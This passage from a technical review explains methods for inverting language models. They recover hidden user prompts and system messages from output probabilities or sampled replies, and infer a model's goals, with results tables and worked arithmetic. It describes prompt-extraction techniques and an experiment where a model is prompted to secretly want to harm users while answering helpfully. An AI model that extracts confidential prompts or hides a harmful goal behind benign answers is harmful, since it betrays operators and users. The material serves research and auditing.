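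The observer sees probabilities, not logits, and the softmax has divided them all by the same total. In log-probabilities, this subtracts the same amount from every logit. As *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, the shift adds at most one dimension to the D that the logits already have. Nazir and colleagues remove it with a log-ratio transform, which compares each token with one fixed reference token r:

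log(p_i / p_r) = ℓ_i − ℓ_r = (w_i − w_r) · h.

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, and w_i is its row in W. The softmax total cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of the numbers in h with fixed weights. The ratios for D tokens give D such sums, which form the vector Ah, where A is a fixed square matrix. If A is invertible, these D ratios contain the same information as h. The inverse model doesn't need to be given A, because it can learn to use Ah just as well as h.

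Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden state of one number, h. The tokens' weights in W are 2, −1 and 0, with the third token as the reference. If h is 0.5, the logits are 1, −0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.629, 0.140 and 0.231. The first log-ratio is log(0.629 / 0.231) = 1, and dividing it by the weight of 2 recovers h = 0.5. The second log-ratio, −0.5, gives the same h, so it is redundant. If h doubles to 1, the log-ratios also double, to 2 and −1, but the probabilities change to 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114.

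The method fails if the chosen tokens are too alike. A token with the same weights as the reference token always has a log-ratio of zero, so it provides no information about h. Nazir and colleagues found that the first D tokens in the vocabulary worked less well, probably because some had nearly redundant weights, so they used D + 100 tokens chosen at random. For Llama 2, this reduces each step from 32,000 numbers to 4,196.

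### Using many steps

PILS feeds one compressed vector per step into T5-base, the same model that Logit2Text uses. Because T5-base accepts only 768 numbers per position, a small trainable network called the adapter first shrinks each vector. The compression that produces the vectors is lossless, but the adapter's output can't preserve every possible hidden state. It only has to keep the hidden states that real prompts produce distinguishable from one another.

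With a single step, PILS recovered 24.3 per cent of familiar prompts from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17.0 per cent for standard Logit2Text and 23.4 per cent for the version tuned to that model. The compression therefore loses nothing that Logit2Text could use. Most of the improvement comes from adding steps. The table shows exact-match rates on Llama 2 Chat for held-out prompts from the training collection, 2M Instructions, and for two unfamiliar sets, Alpaca Code (coding requests) and Anthropic HH.

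| Inverse model | Steps in training | Steps in test | 2M Instructions | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text, tuned | 1 | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Text only | – | – | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

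The best version of PILS exactly recovered 51.1 per cent of prompts similar to its training data, against 23.4 per cent for the best earlier method. On coding requests, which were not in its training data, it recovered 60.5 per cent, against 16.9 per cent for an inverse model that uses only text. It recovered only 13.0 per cent of prompts from Anthropic HH, so its accuracy varies widely across unfamiliar sets of prompts.

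PILS also improved when given more steps than it was trained on. The version trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4 per cent of coding requests from 16 steps and 56.7 per cent from 32. Nazir and colleagues suggest that this works because T5 represents positions relative to one another and had already learned to process longer sequences. The gains eventually level off, and an inverse model trained on a single step did not improve with additional steps. Training on longer sequences still helped, since the version trained on 16 steps did better than one trained on 8 when both were given 32.

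PILS recovered a smaller share of prompts from a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. With 16 steps in training and 32 in the test, it recovered 32.6 per cent of familiar prompts, 21.6 per cent of coding requests and 5.1 per cent of the Anthropic HH prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and instruction-following makes it harder to invert. However, they trained the inverse model for Llama 3 for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which may account for some of the difference.

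Training an inverse model took about a week on four graphics processors. After that, recovering each prompt takes a single run of T5, as in other amortised inference. PILS returns only its most probable prompt, and these experiments don't test whether the probability it gives that prompt is accurate.

### Repetition of the prompt

Later steps provide more evidence partly because models tend to repeat their prompts. When a prompt asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, Llama 2 Chat began its reply by restating the task in almost the same words, and PILS recovered the prompt exactly. Opening pleasantries can take up much of the first 16 tokens, which would explain why exact recovery of coding requests more than doubled between 16 and 32 steps.

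Repetition is even more common in base models, which often copy the prompt word for word. Morris and colleagues tried about 20 ways of asking a model to repeat its prompt. The most successful wording recovered 61.5 per cent of coding requests and 64.5 per cent of Anthropic HH prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2. PILS, trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, recovered 48.1 per cent of the coding requests and 35.4 per cent of the HH prompts. This comparison favours asking, because the researchers chose the best wording after seeing the test results. No wording recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, whose further training discourages verbatim repetition.

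Nazir and colleagues tracked how PILS's estimate of the prompt changed as it received more steps. In one case, PILS recovered the prompt word "afraid" with confidence only after the reply used "fear". In the same prompt, "felt" became recoverable after the reply used "have", which has no obvious connection with it. Repetition and paraphrase therefore explain only some of the gain from later steps. They also can't explain the 24.3 per cent of prompts that PILS recovered from one step, because the language model had not written anything by then.

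Chat models should be harder to invert than base models if repetition is the main source of evidence, but the results are mixed. On Anthropic HH, PILS recovered 35.4 per cent of prompts from the base model and 9.9 per cent from the chat model under the same conditions. Many of these prompts ask for something harmful, and Llama 2 Chat's refusals use stock phrases that could follow many other prompts. On coding requests, PILS recovered 48.1 per cent from the base model and 56.7 per cent from the chat model. Suhail and colleagues, who invert Qwen3-0.6B from its text alone, also found the chat version easier, with exact matches for about 65 per cent of prompts compared with 35 per cent for the base version. A chat model that stays on the subject of a request may reveal more than a base model that drifts away from it.

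### Transfer to other models

PILS loses almost half its token F1 when the predictions come from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead of the 7-billion-parameter version it was trained on, as shown earlier. Logit2Text has the same weakness. On familiar prompts, its token F1 for the chat models fell from 75.8 on the 7-billion-parameter version to 43.6 on the 13-billion one and 43.1 on the 70-billion one. It fell less for the base models, from 77.7 to 54.9 and 53.0. The change of model seems to matter more than the difference in size, since token F1 was only slightly lower on the 70-billion versions than on the 13-billion ones.

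Logit2Text can transfer only between models with the same vocabulary. PILS can also transfer to models with other vocabularies, as long as enough tokens are in both. Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral and 9,651 with Llama 3. For each prediction by the new model, Nazir and colleagues find the Llama 2 hidden state that would come closest to producing the same log-probabilities for the shared tokens. This is a least-squares problem:

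find x to minimise ‖W_shared x − log p_shared‖².

They then compress the predictions that Llama 2 would make from x and give the result to PILS. The formula fits logits (W_shared x) to log-probabilities, which are logits minus a constant from the softmax. Unless the program accounts for that constant, the fit has to change x to compensate, which can distort the result. Adding an adjustable constant to the fit would avoid this.

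Better conversion might not be enough. In the synonym test, much of the trace of earlier words was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Two models can agree on the likely next words and still differ in these small probabilities, which depend on the details of each model's training. This would fit Nazir and colleagues' suspicion that PILS relies on quirks of its target. The advantage of PILS over Logit2Text mostly disappears on the 13-billion-parameter model, and on Anthropic HH PILS does worse, scoring 23.8 against 32.5.

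### System messages

Nazir and colleagues also tested PILS on two public collections of system messages, Awesome and Store. They sent Llama 2 Chat one short question asking who it was, and gave PILS the predictions from 64 steps of the reply. They then trained PILS further on 50 messages from each collection. To prevent overfitting, they adjusted only the attention layers in T5's encoder. The table shows token F1.

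| Collection | Test messages | Text only | PILS | PILS after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awesome | 103 | 25.3 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| Store | 29 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 43.7 |

The same version of PILS scored 88.9 on familiar prompts, so it recovers system messages much less well even after further training. It was clearly better than the text-only inverse model on Awesome, but its initial lead of 1.9 points on Store was smaller than its score's standard error of 2.4 points. The gain from further training is also more certain on Awesome, because the Store test has only 29 messages. If the messages in a collection share stock phrases, PILS could learn those from 50 examples and score higher without getting better at inferring the rest.

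The scores are probably low partly because models are trained to keep system messages private, and perhaps also because Nazir and colleagues asked only one question. Suppose a message tells the model to act as a travel guide and never to discuss prices. When asked who it is, the model will probably say it is a travel guide, but the rule about prices may have little effect on its predictions. The text-only inverse model used 64 sentences from replies to four requests, including requests for example questions and situations in which the model would be useful. PILS might recover more of a system message from a similar range of questions, but Nazir and colleagues used one so that the system message would be the main influence on the reply.

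## Recovering a hidden prompt from text alone

PILS, the inverse model that Nazir and colleagues built, needs the target model's next-token probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. From text alone, an observer of a model with Llama 2's vocabulary sees one chosen token at each step instead of 32,000 probabilities.

Sampling many replies to the same prompt recovers some of the information about token probabilities that a single reply lacks. A first token with a probability of 0.1 will appear about six times in 64 replies, which is enough for a rough estimate. A token with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear at all, and much of the information about the prompt is in the probabilities of such rare tokens.

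Extra replies also help because each may reflect a different part of the prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which resource is non-renewable. One reply gives only the answer, coal. Another begins "Of the options given", which shows that the prompt listed options, and a third includes coal's label, option D.

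Replies sampled separately are independent once the prompt is fixed, so their likelihoods multiply, just as they do across an agent's successive turns. If each reply is three times as likely under prompt A as under prompt B, four replies together are 81 times as likely under A. This works only if the model samples at random. If it always picks its most probable token, it gives the same reply each time it gets the same question, so the observer has to vary the question.

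### Output2prompt

Zhang and colleagues' inverse model, output2prompt, uses only text. Like Logit2Text, it is based on T5-base. Its encoder processes 64 replies to one hidden prompt, and its decoder writes the prompt. Nazir and colleagues later compared output2prompt with PILS.

An ordinary encoder compares every token with every other token. For 64 replies of 64 tokens each, that is about 16.8 million comparisons. Output2prompt compares tokens only within the same reply, which cuts the number to about 262,000. A version that makes all the comparisons was slightly more accurate, recovering 25.0 per cent of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, against 21.1 per cent for Output2prompt.

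Training output2prompt took 30,000 prompts and four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Logit2Text needed about two million prompts. On the base version of Llama 2, output2prompt recovered 41.0 per cent of prompts exactly, while Logit2Text recovered under 30 per cent even though it had the model's probabilities. Logit2Text uses the probabilities from only one step, whereas the 64 replies given to output2prompt contain up to a few thousand tokens. On Llama 2 Chat, Logit2Text stayed slightly ahead.

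Extra replies stop helping much fairly soon. Going from 64 to 256 replies raised BLEU, the measure of shared phrases, only from 56.8 to 57.7 out of 100. The variety of the replies matters more: when Zhang and colleagues made the sampling less random by lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0.

Output2prompt does much worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. On ShareGPT, it recovered almost no prompts exactly, and its BLEU score was 2.5. Zhang and colleagues still report a success rate of over 75 per cent on new datasets, which they measured by asking GPT-4o whether the true and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. For the four unfamiliar collections they tested without further training, GPT-4o answered yes in 44, 63, 66 and 77 per cent of cases, so the rate was above 75 per cent for only one of them.

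They also report similarity in meaning, which can be high even when much of the original is missing. The version for system messages was trained on messages of about 200 tokens and tends to write about 200 tokens whatever the original length. For messages averaging 433 tokens, its outputs averaged 204 tokens but still scored 97.4 out of 100 for similarity.

### Inv2A

T5 has no information about the model it has to invert. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the target model has already learned how prompts and outputs are related, so an inverse model should reuse it. Feeding GPT-2's outputs back into GPT-2 gave a BLEU score of only 4.75. Their method, Inv2A, therefore puts a trained encoder in front of the target model.

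The T5 encoder turns an output into a series of vectors, and a linear layer converts these to the form of the target model's token embeddings. The target model, whose weights stay frozen, receives the vectors together with the output itself and generates the prompt.

Training begins with a contrastive step, which teaches the encoder to ignore random differences between replies to the same prompt. For a given reply, let s⁺ be the similarity between its encoding and that of another reply to the same prompt. The loss is

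−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ)],

where the sum runs over that reply and replies to other prompts, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 1, s⁺ is 2, and the similarities to replies from two other prompts are 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. If s⁺ rises to 3, the loss falls to 0.17. GRAML's training on pairs of trajectories has the same effect of pulling together behaviour that shares a goal.

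The supervised step uses pairs of outputs and true prompts. A fifth of the pairs train the linear layer alone, and the rest train the layer and the encoder together, with the usual loss for predicting each token of the prompt.

An optional check then looks for a better guess when the first one explains the output poorly:

1. The target model rewrites the observed output in several ways that keep its meaning.
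2. Inv2A recovers a prompt from each rewritten version.
3. The target model calculates how probable the original output would be under each recovered prompt.
4. The method keeps the prompt with the highest probability, or starts another round from the best candidates.

The main comparison omits this check. It uses Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each dataset. The user-prompt columns average results over eight instruction datasets, with one output per prompt. The system messages come from one dataset, with eight outputs per message. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged that the true and recovered messages would produce similar outputs.

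| Method | User prompts, BLEU | User prompts, exact | System messages, BLEU | System messages, exact | System messages, judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text | 21.5 | 0.05% | 9.6 | 0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o with four examples | 26.8 | 4.3% | 11.0 | 0% | 72.8% |
| Output2prompt | 35.3 | 4.0% | 21.3 | 0% | 79.2% |
| Inv2A | 41.8 | 10.4% | 24.3 | 0.4% | 94.2% |

Ye and colleagues report that Inv2A outscores output2prompt by an average of 4.77 BLEU points. This is the mean of its leads on user prompts (6.44) and system messages (3.09), so the single dataset of system messages counts as much as the eight datasets of user prompts combined. Inv2A recovered two of 500 system messages exactly (0.4 per cent), and the rival methods recovered none.

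Inv2A also needs less data. Ye and colleagues' headline claim is that it performs comparably with 80 per cent less, and in their experiments it needed 20 to 30 per cent as much.

Some of Inv2A's lead over output2prompt may come from the set-up. Output2prompt had one or eight outputs here instead of the 64 it was designed for. In its own tests, with 64 sentences per message and GPT-3.5 as the target, it reached a BLEU score of 36.8 on system messages from the same collection. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model on 50,000 examples from each dataset. Because the target does the decoding in Inv2A, it may have learned what the prompts in each dataset look like.

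Tests of individual components give only weak support to the idea that the method works because of the target's own knowledge. The full method scored 35.2 BLEU in these tests. Replacing the target with a different language model, Qwen2, as the decoder lowered this only to 33.4, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any large pretrained decoder. Leaving out the contrastive step gave 33.9. Fine-tuning the target to write prompts directly, without the encoder, gave 26.5, and withholding the raw output from the decoder gave 16.5. The optional check raised the score to 36.0.

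Inv2A scored 2 to 9 BLEU points higher than output2prompt on outputs from four other language models, without further training. On Anthropic HH, the dataset that differs most from Inv2A's training data, GPT-4o with four examples recovered about as many exact prompts as Inv2A. Unlike Inv2A, GPT-4o also needs no access to the target model's weights.

### PTP

PTP, short for previous-token prediction, is the reversed language model that Suhail and colleagues train on the target's own text. It has the same design as the target, Qwen3-0.6B, but starts from random weights. The method relies on the fact that a sequence has the same probability whichever end one starts from:

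p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = p(s₁) p(s₂ | s₁) p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) = p(s₃) p(s₂ | s₃) p(s₁ | s₂, s₃).

An ordinary language model learns the factors in the first product, and PTP learns those in the second. If the sequence is a prompt x followed by a reply y, a PTP model can sample from p(x | y), the posterior over prompts, by continuing backwards from the reply. The observer can draw several samples to get a range of candidate prompts. For a reply about finding out competitors' pricing strategies, Suhail and colleagues list seven samples, one of which matches the true prompt word for word.

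They tested PTP on 100 prompts from ShareGPT, trying to recover each prompt from one reply. They then gave the recovered prompts to the target model to see whether it would produce similar replies. The table compares PTP with versions of output2prompt trained on different data and a search method that trains no inverse model. "Meaning" is similarity in meaning, out of 100.

| Method | Prompt, BLEU | Prompt, meaning | Reply, BLEU | Reply, meaning |
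|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP, then 400 ShareGPT prompts | 63.1 | 86.1 | 64.9 | 88.1 |
| Output2prompt, 30,000 instructions, then 400 ShareGPT prompts | 40.6 | 89.4 | 33.6 | 86.2 |
| Output2prompt, 30,000 instructions | 34.3 | 87.7 | 27.9 | 83.8 |
| Output2prompt, 400 ShareGPT prompts | 33.5 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 70.6 |
| Search without training | 2.4 | 65.3 | 14.4 | 88.8 |

PTP recovers the wording of prompts much better than output2prompt, but output2prompt is slightly better at recovering their meaning. This is partly because PTP recovers many prompts almost perfectly but gets others badly wrong.

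Its reported exact-match scores are harder to interpret. A prompt recovered word for word has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of exact matches. Yet PTP scores 64.8 on exact match and 63.6 on token F1, and the best version of output2prompt scores 25.4 and 21.0. The exact-match measure probably gives partial credit, perhaps for each token in the right position. The 65 per cent reported for the chat model is therefore unlikely to be the share of prompts that PTP recovered exactly.

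PTP's lead also depends on the 400 ShareGPT prompts in its final stage of training. When Suhail and colleagues used 30,000 instructions from another collection instead, BLEU on the ShareGPT test fell to 25.8 for prompts and 13.3 for replies. Output2prompt scored 34.3 and 27.9 after training on the same kind of instructions. PTP may well be weaker if neither method was trained on prompts like those in the test.

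To check whether PTP's advantage comes from its architecture, the researchers swapped the architectures of PTP and output2prompt. Output2prompt built on Qwen scored at most 6.0 BLEU, and PTP built on T5 scored 2.7. The Qwen architecture alone doesn't explain PTP's results, but the swap gave each method an architecture that suits it badly.

Suhail and colleagues also applied the inverse model to replies from GPT-4o. The recovered prompts contained few of the original words, but they conclude that the prompts keep the original intent. Their example makes this doubtful, because the recovered prompt is on a similar subject but asks for something different. The true prompt asks how to approach competitors to find out their pricing strategies, and GPT-4o's reply warns that asking directly could break competition law. The recovered prompt asks about trends in pricing and ways to increase market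 share, and GPT-4o's new reply is about how a company should set its own prices.

### Two standards of success

An inverse model can succeed by recovering the original prompt or by finding any prompt that produces the same output. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to the answer "2". A method that guesses the wrong one fails by the first standard but passes by the second.

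In the PTP experiments, a recovered prompt's similarity in meaning to the original did not reliably predict how similar its reply would be. The search method's prompts were much less like the originals in meaning than PTP's, at 65 against 86, but their replies were about as close to the original replies. When output2prompt was trained on only 400 prompts, its recovered prompts scored 87 for meaning but their replies scored only 71, so small errors in a prompt can change the reply considerably.

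Whether an observer needs the exact prompt depends on the observer's purpose. Zhang and colleagues consider exact recovery "overkill" for copying an application, because a prompt with the same overall meaning is enough. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues aim to reconstruct the exact input so that investigators can analyse an incident after it happens. A different input that produces the same output would mislead them.

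An observer who wants to learn the model's goal should judge a guess at the hidden prompt by what it instructs the model to do, including in situations the observer has not seen. Neither reproducing the model's reply nor matching the prompt's wording is quite the right standard. Suppose a hidden prompt tells a model to recommend the cheapest hotel, and when asked about Rome it names the Hotel Aurora. The guess "recommend the Hotel Aurora" reproduces that reply but would fail for a question about Paris. The guess "always suggest whichever place costs least" shares almost no words with the original but describes the same goal.

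A recovered prompt should therefore be tested on new questions as well as on the output it was inferred from. Even these tests can miss part of the goal. Zhang and colleagues describe a system message that makes a model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", after which it becomes a futurist. A guess that mentions only the historian will pass any test that doesn't include that word.

### Training the inverse model by reward

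Supervised learning trains an inverse model to predict the true prompt. Reinforcement learning can instead reward it for finding any prompt that makes the observed output likely. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to train an inverse model, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model.

The researchers took a million 64-token passages of web text, had the target model continue each one, and trained a copy of Llama to recover the passage from the continuation. They then trained this inverse model further on 25,000 new continuations, without using the original passages. The inverse model proposed five prompts for each continuation, and the target model calculated how probable the continuation was under each prompt. The researchers compared the prompts in pairs and used direct preference optimisation to train the inverse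 model to favour the prompt that made the continuation more probable.

Later rounds penalised prompts that earlier rounds had found. The table shows results on 4,096 test continuations. The first two columns give the log-probability of the continuation under the recovered prompt (closer to zero is better). Diversity is the entropy of the inverse model's guesses.

| Training | Average guess | Best of several guesses | Diversity |
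|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| One round of reward | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

If these are per-token averages, one round of reward raised the typical probability of each token from about 29 to 40 per cent. It also cut diversity by more than half, because many of the inverse model's prompts used the shortcut of telling the target to repeat the output. Later rounds produced other approaches, such as introducing the output as a famous quotation.

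The shortcut is a consequence of rewarding p(y | x) alone, since Bayes' rule also includes the prior p(x). Li and colleagues add terms for how natural the prompt is and how varied the guesses are. With q for the inverse model and equal weight on all three terms, the objective becomes

E[log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log q(x | y)] = log p(y) − KL(q(· | y) ‖ p(· | y)).

The first term on the right does not depend on the inverse model, so the best q is the true posterior. Reward training would then have the same target as supervised training on prompts drawn from the same prior.

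In practice, Li and colleagues gave the prior a weight of 0.1 and the variety term a weight of 0.6. Suppose the output in their example, "over the lazy dog", has a probability of 0.90 after "The quick brown fox jumps" and 0.99 after an instruction to repeat it, and that the first prompt is 1,000 times as common. If these are the only two candidates, the posterior for the first prompt is 0.999. Under their weights, the best q gives it only 0.73. Rewarding only the probability of the output would select the instruction to repeat it.

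Li and colleagues looked for a prompt that works at least as well as the original, whether or not it is the same, so these experiments don't show which kind of training better recovers the original text. An observer who wants to infer the goal has reason to prefer supervised training when true prompts are available. Reward training is useful when they aren't, as long as the prior keeps enough weight.

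Reinforcement learning can also directly reward recovering the true instructions. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to list the instructions that another model, the target, has received. For each example, it generates a group of candidate lists, and a language model judge compares them with the true list. Candidates score higher for covering the real instructions and lower for inventing others, and training favours those that score above the rest of their group. A candidate that only told the target to repeat its output would earn no reward. But the method needs the true instructions for training, and it uses the target's internal activations, which an observer with only text does not have.

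## Inferring goals without training an inverse model

A general-purpose language model has already learned a lot about how people and programs behave, so an observer may not need to train an inverse model. The observer can describe the situation, list the candidate goals and ask the model to name the likeliest. Alternatively, the observer can give the model each candidate goal in turn and calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under that goal. This second method uses the language model as a forward model and applies Bayes' rule to infer the goal. In their basic form, neither method needs behaviour labelled with goals.

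### Asking which goal explains the actions

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the kind of planning problem that GRNet solves. Each model received a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score every candidate, with scores adding up to one, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its answer. The problems came from the blocks domain, DriverLog, a simple domain called Campus with only two candidate goals, and Dock-Worker Robots, where plans average 52 actions.

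The table gives accuracy and then precision, both in per cent. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, while GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B are small models that the researchers ran on their own machine.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 / 39.4 | 69.0 / 63.7 | 98.8 / 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 / 27.6 | 76.7 / 54.3 | 96.9 / 94.2 |
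| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 / 14.9 | 45.5 / 32.1 | 78.5 / 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 / 16.4 | 36.4 / 22.6 | 44.8 / 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 24.5 / 23.9 |

Accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among the goals tied for the top score, so a model that gives all 21 candidates the same score is always counted as correct. Precision divides the credit by the number of tied goals, like the revised scoring in the GRNet tests. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average and landmark counting returned 1.3. In the blocks domain, GPT-OSS returned 6.6 of about 20 candidates, and a random selection of that size would include the true goal a third of the time. GPT-OSS has higher precision than landmark counting when all the actions are visible, but lower precision when any are missing.

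When every action is visible, a short program could solve most of these problems by applying the actions to the starting state and checking which candidate goal holds at the end, but GPT-5.4 still made mistakes. In one case it got the order of a ten-block tower wrong. In another, the agent put U on T and C on U, which completed one of the candidate goals, but GPT-5.4 ranked a candidate with a taller tower above it because the agent was probably still building. This is partly due to the prompt, which doesn't specify whether the list of actions is complete or mention that it may have gaps. GPT-OSS once gave all 21 goals equal scores because the visible actions, taken as a complete list, broke the rules of the domain.

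The gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may have more to do with how much each model reasoned than with their knowledge of planning. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem on average, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o's 900 for the same form. GPT-OSS therefore probably worked through the actions before scoring the goals, and GPT-5.4 probably did little of this. Gusmão and colleagues put the scores before the explanation so that a model could not adjust its scores to suit its explanation, and they leave open whether the reverse order would help. Researchers do not appear to have published the same test on later models. Because each problem was run only once and GPT-5.4 reasoned so little, these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

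Qwen's scores mostly reflect missing answers. It returned an average of 0.1 to 0.3 goals per problem, so on most problems it named none, sometimes after producing about 12,000 tokens. In DriverLog it got 81 per cent of problems right with 70 per cent of the actions visible but none right with all of them visible, which bad reasoning could hardly explain. When it did name a goal with every action visible, it was usually correct. Some of its outputs do show bad reasoning: it once chose a goal that was not on the list, and it rejected one sequence with gaps as impossible. But Qwen so seldom produced a usable answer that the test is weak evidence of how well it infers goals.

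No test includes both GRNet and these models, but their results against landmark counting allow a rough comparison. With 30 per cent of the actions visible, and credit split between tied goals, GRNet beat landmark counting by about 15 points in the blocks domain and 17 in DriverLog. On the same measure, GPT-OSS scored 19 points below landmark counting in blocks and 4 below in DriverLog. The problems were different, and the versions of landmark counting may have been too, but training on plans from the domain does seem to help when evidence is scarce. It also makes inference much faster. GRNet takes 0.06 seconds, compared with one or two minutes for GPT-OSS.

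### Asking a model which prompt it received

A language model might be better at explaining its own behaviour than another agent's. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, Introspect-Bench, that includes a test of this. A model receives one of its own responses along with several wordings of a question, and has to pick the wording that produced the response. The researchers describe this ability as finding the input z that maximises π(τ | z), the probability of the output τ given z. By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable input when all inputs have equal priors. They used only questions whose wordings led to clearly different responses, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

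Scores ranged from 36 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 61 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Guessing would score either 20 or 33 per cent, because Naphade and colleagues describe five wordings to choose from, but the prompt they print has three. If there were three, the weakest models did no better than guessing, since the standard error on 200 questions is about 3 points. The same models scored over 90 per cent at guessing a secret word from ten clues written by another copy of the same model, but those clues were meant to reveal the word.

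Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better than other models predicted it. This suggests that models have some usable information about themselves, though the average does not show whether that information helps with the inverse task. An observer with access to a model's probabilities can use the formula more directly, by calculating π(τ | z) for each wording and choosing the wording with the highest value.

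### Measuring how probable the actions are

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, measure probabilities in this way to infer what a person is looking for in a simulated apartment. Each hypothesis combines a goal with a belief about where things are. A language model receives the state, the goal and the belief, and gives the probability of the person's next action. The method compares two hypotheses by summing the log ratio of their action probabilities over all the steps, together with a term for how plausible each belief is.

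Asking models directly worked poorly on the same benchmark. Given text descriptions, GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the questions about goals correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 51 per cent. Measuring with Llama 3.1, without further training, gave 51 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter version and 60 per cent with the 405-billion-parameter version. Llama also received information from video, but GPT-4V, which had video too, scored only 35 per cent when asked.

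Training helped a good deal more. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to predict actions, using 1,000 simulated videos with labelled goals and beliefs, and its score rose to 69 per cent. They then used it to correct the largest model, which would have been expensive to train:

corrected probability ∝ p_large(a) × p_trained(a) / p_untrained(a),

where both models in the fraction are small. Suppose the large model gives "open the cabinet" a probability of 0.6 and "open the fridge" 0.4, and training has moved the small model from 0.5 for each to 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.96 and 0.16, so the corrected probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14. This brought the 405-billion-parameter model to 77 per cent, and it did almost as well when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle. Most of the improvement came from one of the four kinds of goal question, on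 which its score rose from 21 to 77 per cent.

These gains came from training a forward model on states and actions with known goals. An inverse model could train on the same examples, so measuring saves no labelling here unless the observer accepts the 60 per cent that the untrained model achieved.

### Persona-header likelihood evaluation

Inferring goals without training an inverse model has worked better on text, where the language model is predicting the kind of data it was trained on. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) uses a method called persona-header likelihood evaluation to infer which hidden prompt a chat model received. The method relies on a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

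In the main experiment, Olmo 3 7B Instruct is given a hidden prompt. The prompt says that the model secretly wants to harm the user, but that it has no opportunity to do so in this situation and should be helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answers everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removes every answer containing words such as "harm" or "secret", and then every answer that a language model judge finds harmful or odd, so the observer sees no misbehaviour. On separate questions that made harm easy, the model gave harmful answers 5.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the prompt.

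For each hypothesis, the base model receives a short transcript that opens with a description of the assistant, such as one that secretly wants to harm the user, followed by the question. The score for an answer x to question q is the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q).

One example question is about a group project in which one member has done very little. The answer advises talking to that member privately, which does not look sinister to a human reader. It scores +0.7 for secret harm over a secret wish to be the user's closest friend, so the answer is about twice as likely under the harm description than under the friend description.

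One answer is weak evidence, so the method adds up the scores from 30 answers to different questions. Amram reports the AUC, the chance that a set of answers from the first model scores higher than a set from the second, where 0.5 is guessing. For secret harm against no hidden prompt, the AUC is 0.62 with one answer and 0.94 with 30. This is about what one would expect from adding independent scores. The average difference between the two models grows in proportion to the number of answers k, while the random variation grows only with √k. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

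AUC(k) = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(AUC(1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.62, the formula gives 0.83 for ten answers and 0.95 for 30.

### The Neyman–Pearson ceiling

The best possible score would be the ratio of Olmo Instruct's true probabilities of writing the answer under the actual hidden prompts. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that no other test between two fully specified hypotheses detects more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. A trained inverse model could therefore approach the performance of this ratio but not exceed it. This limit is approximate in this experiment because the probabilities ignore the filtering.

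In distinguishing secret harm from no hidden prompt, the generating model reaches an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer, while the base model reaches 0.62. By the formula above, the base model would need nearly 40 answers to match that. Scoring with a different model and a rough description of the prompt therefore loses most of the evidence in each answer.

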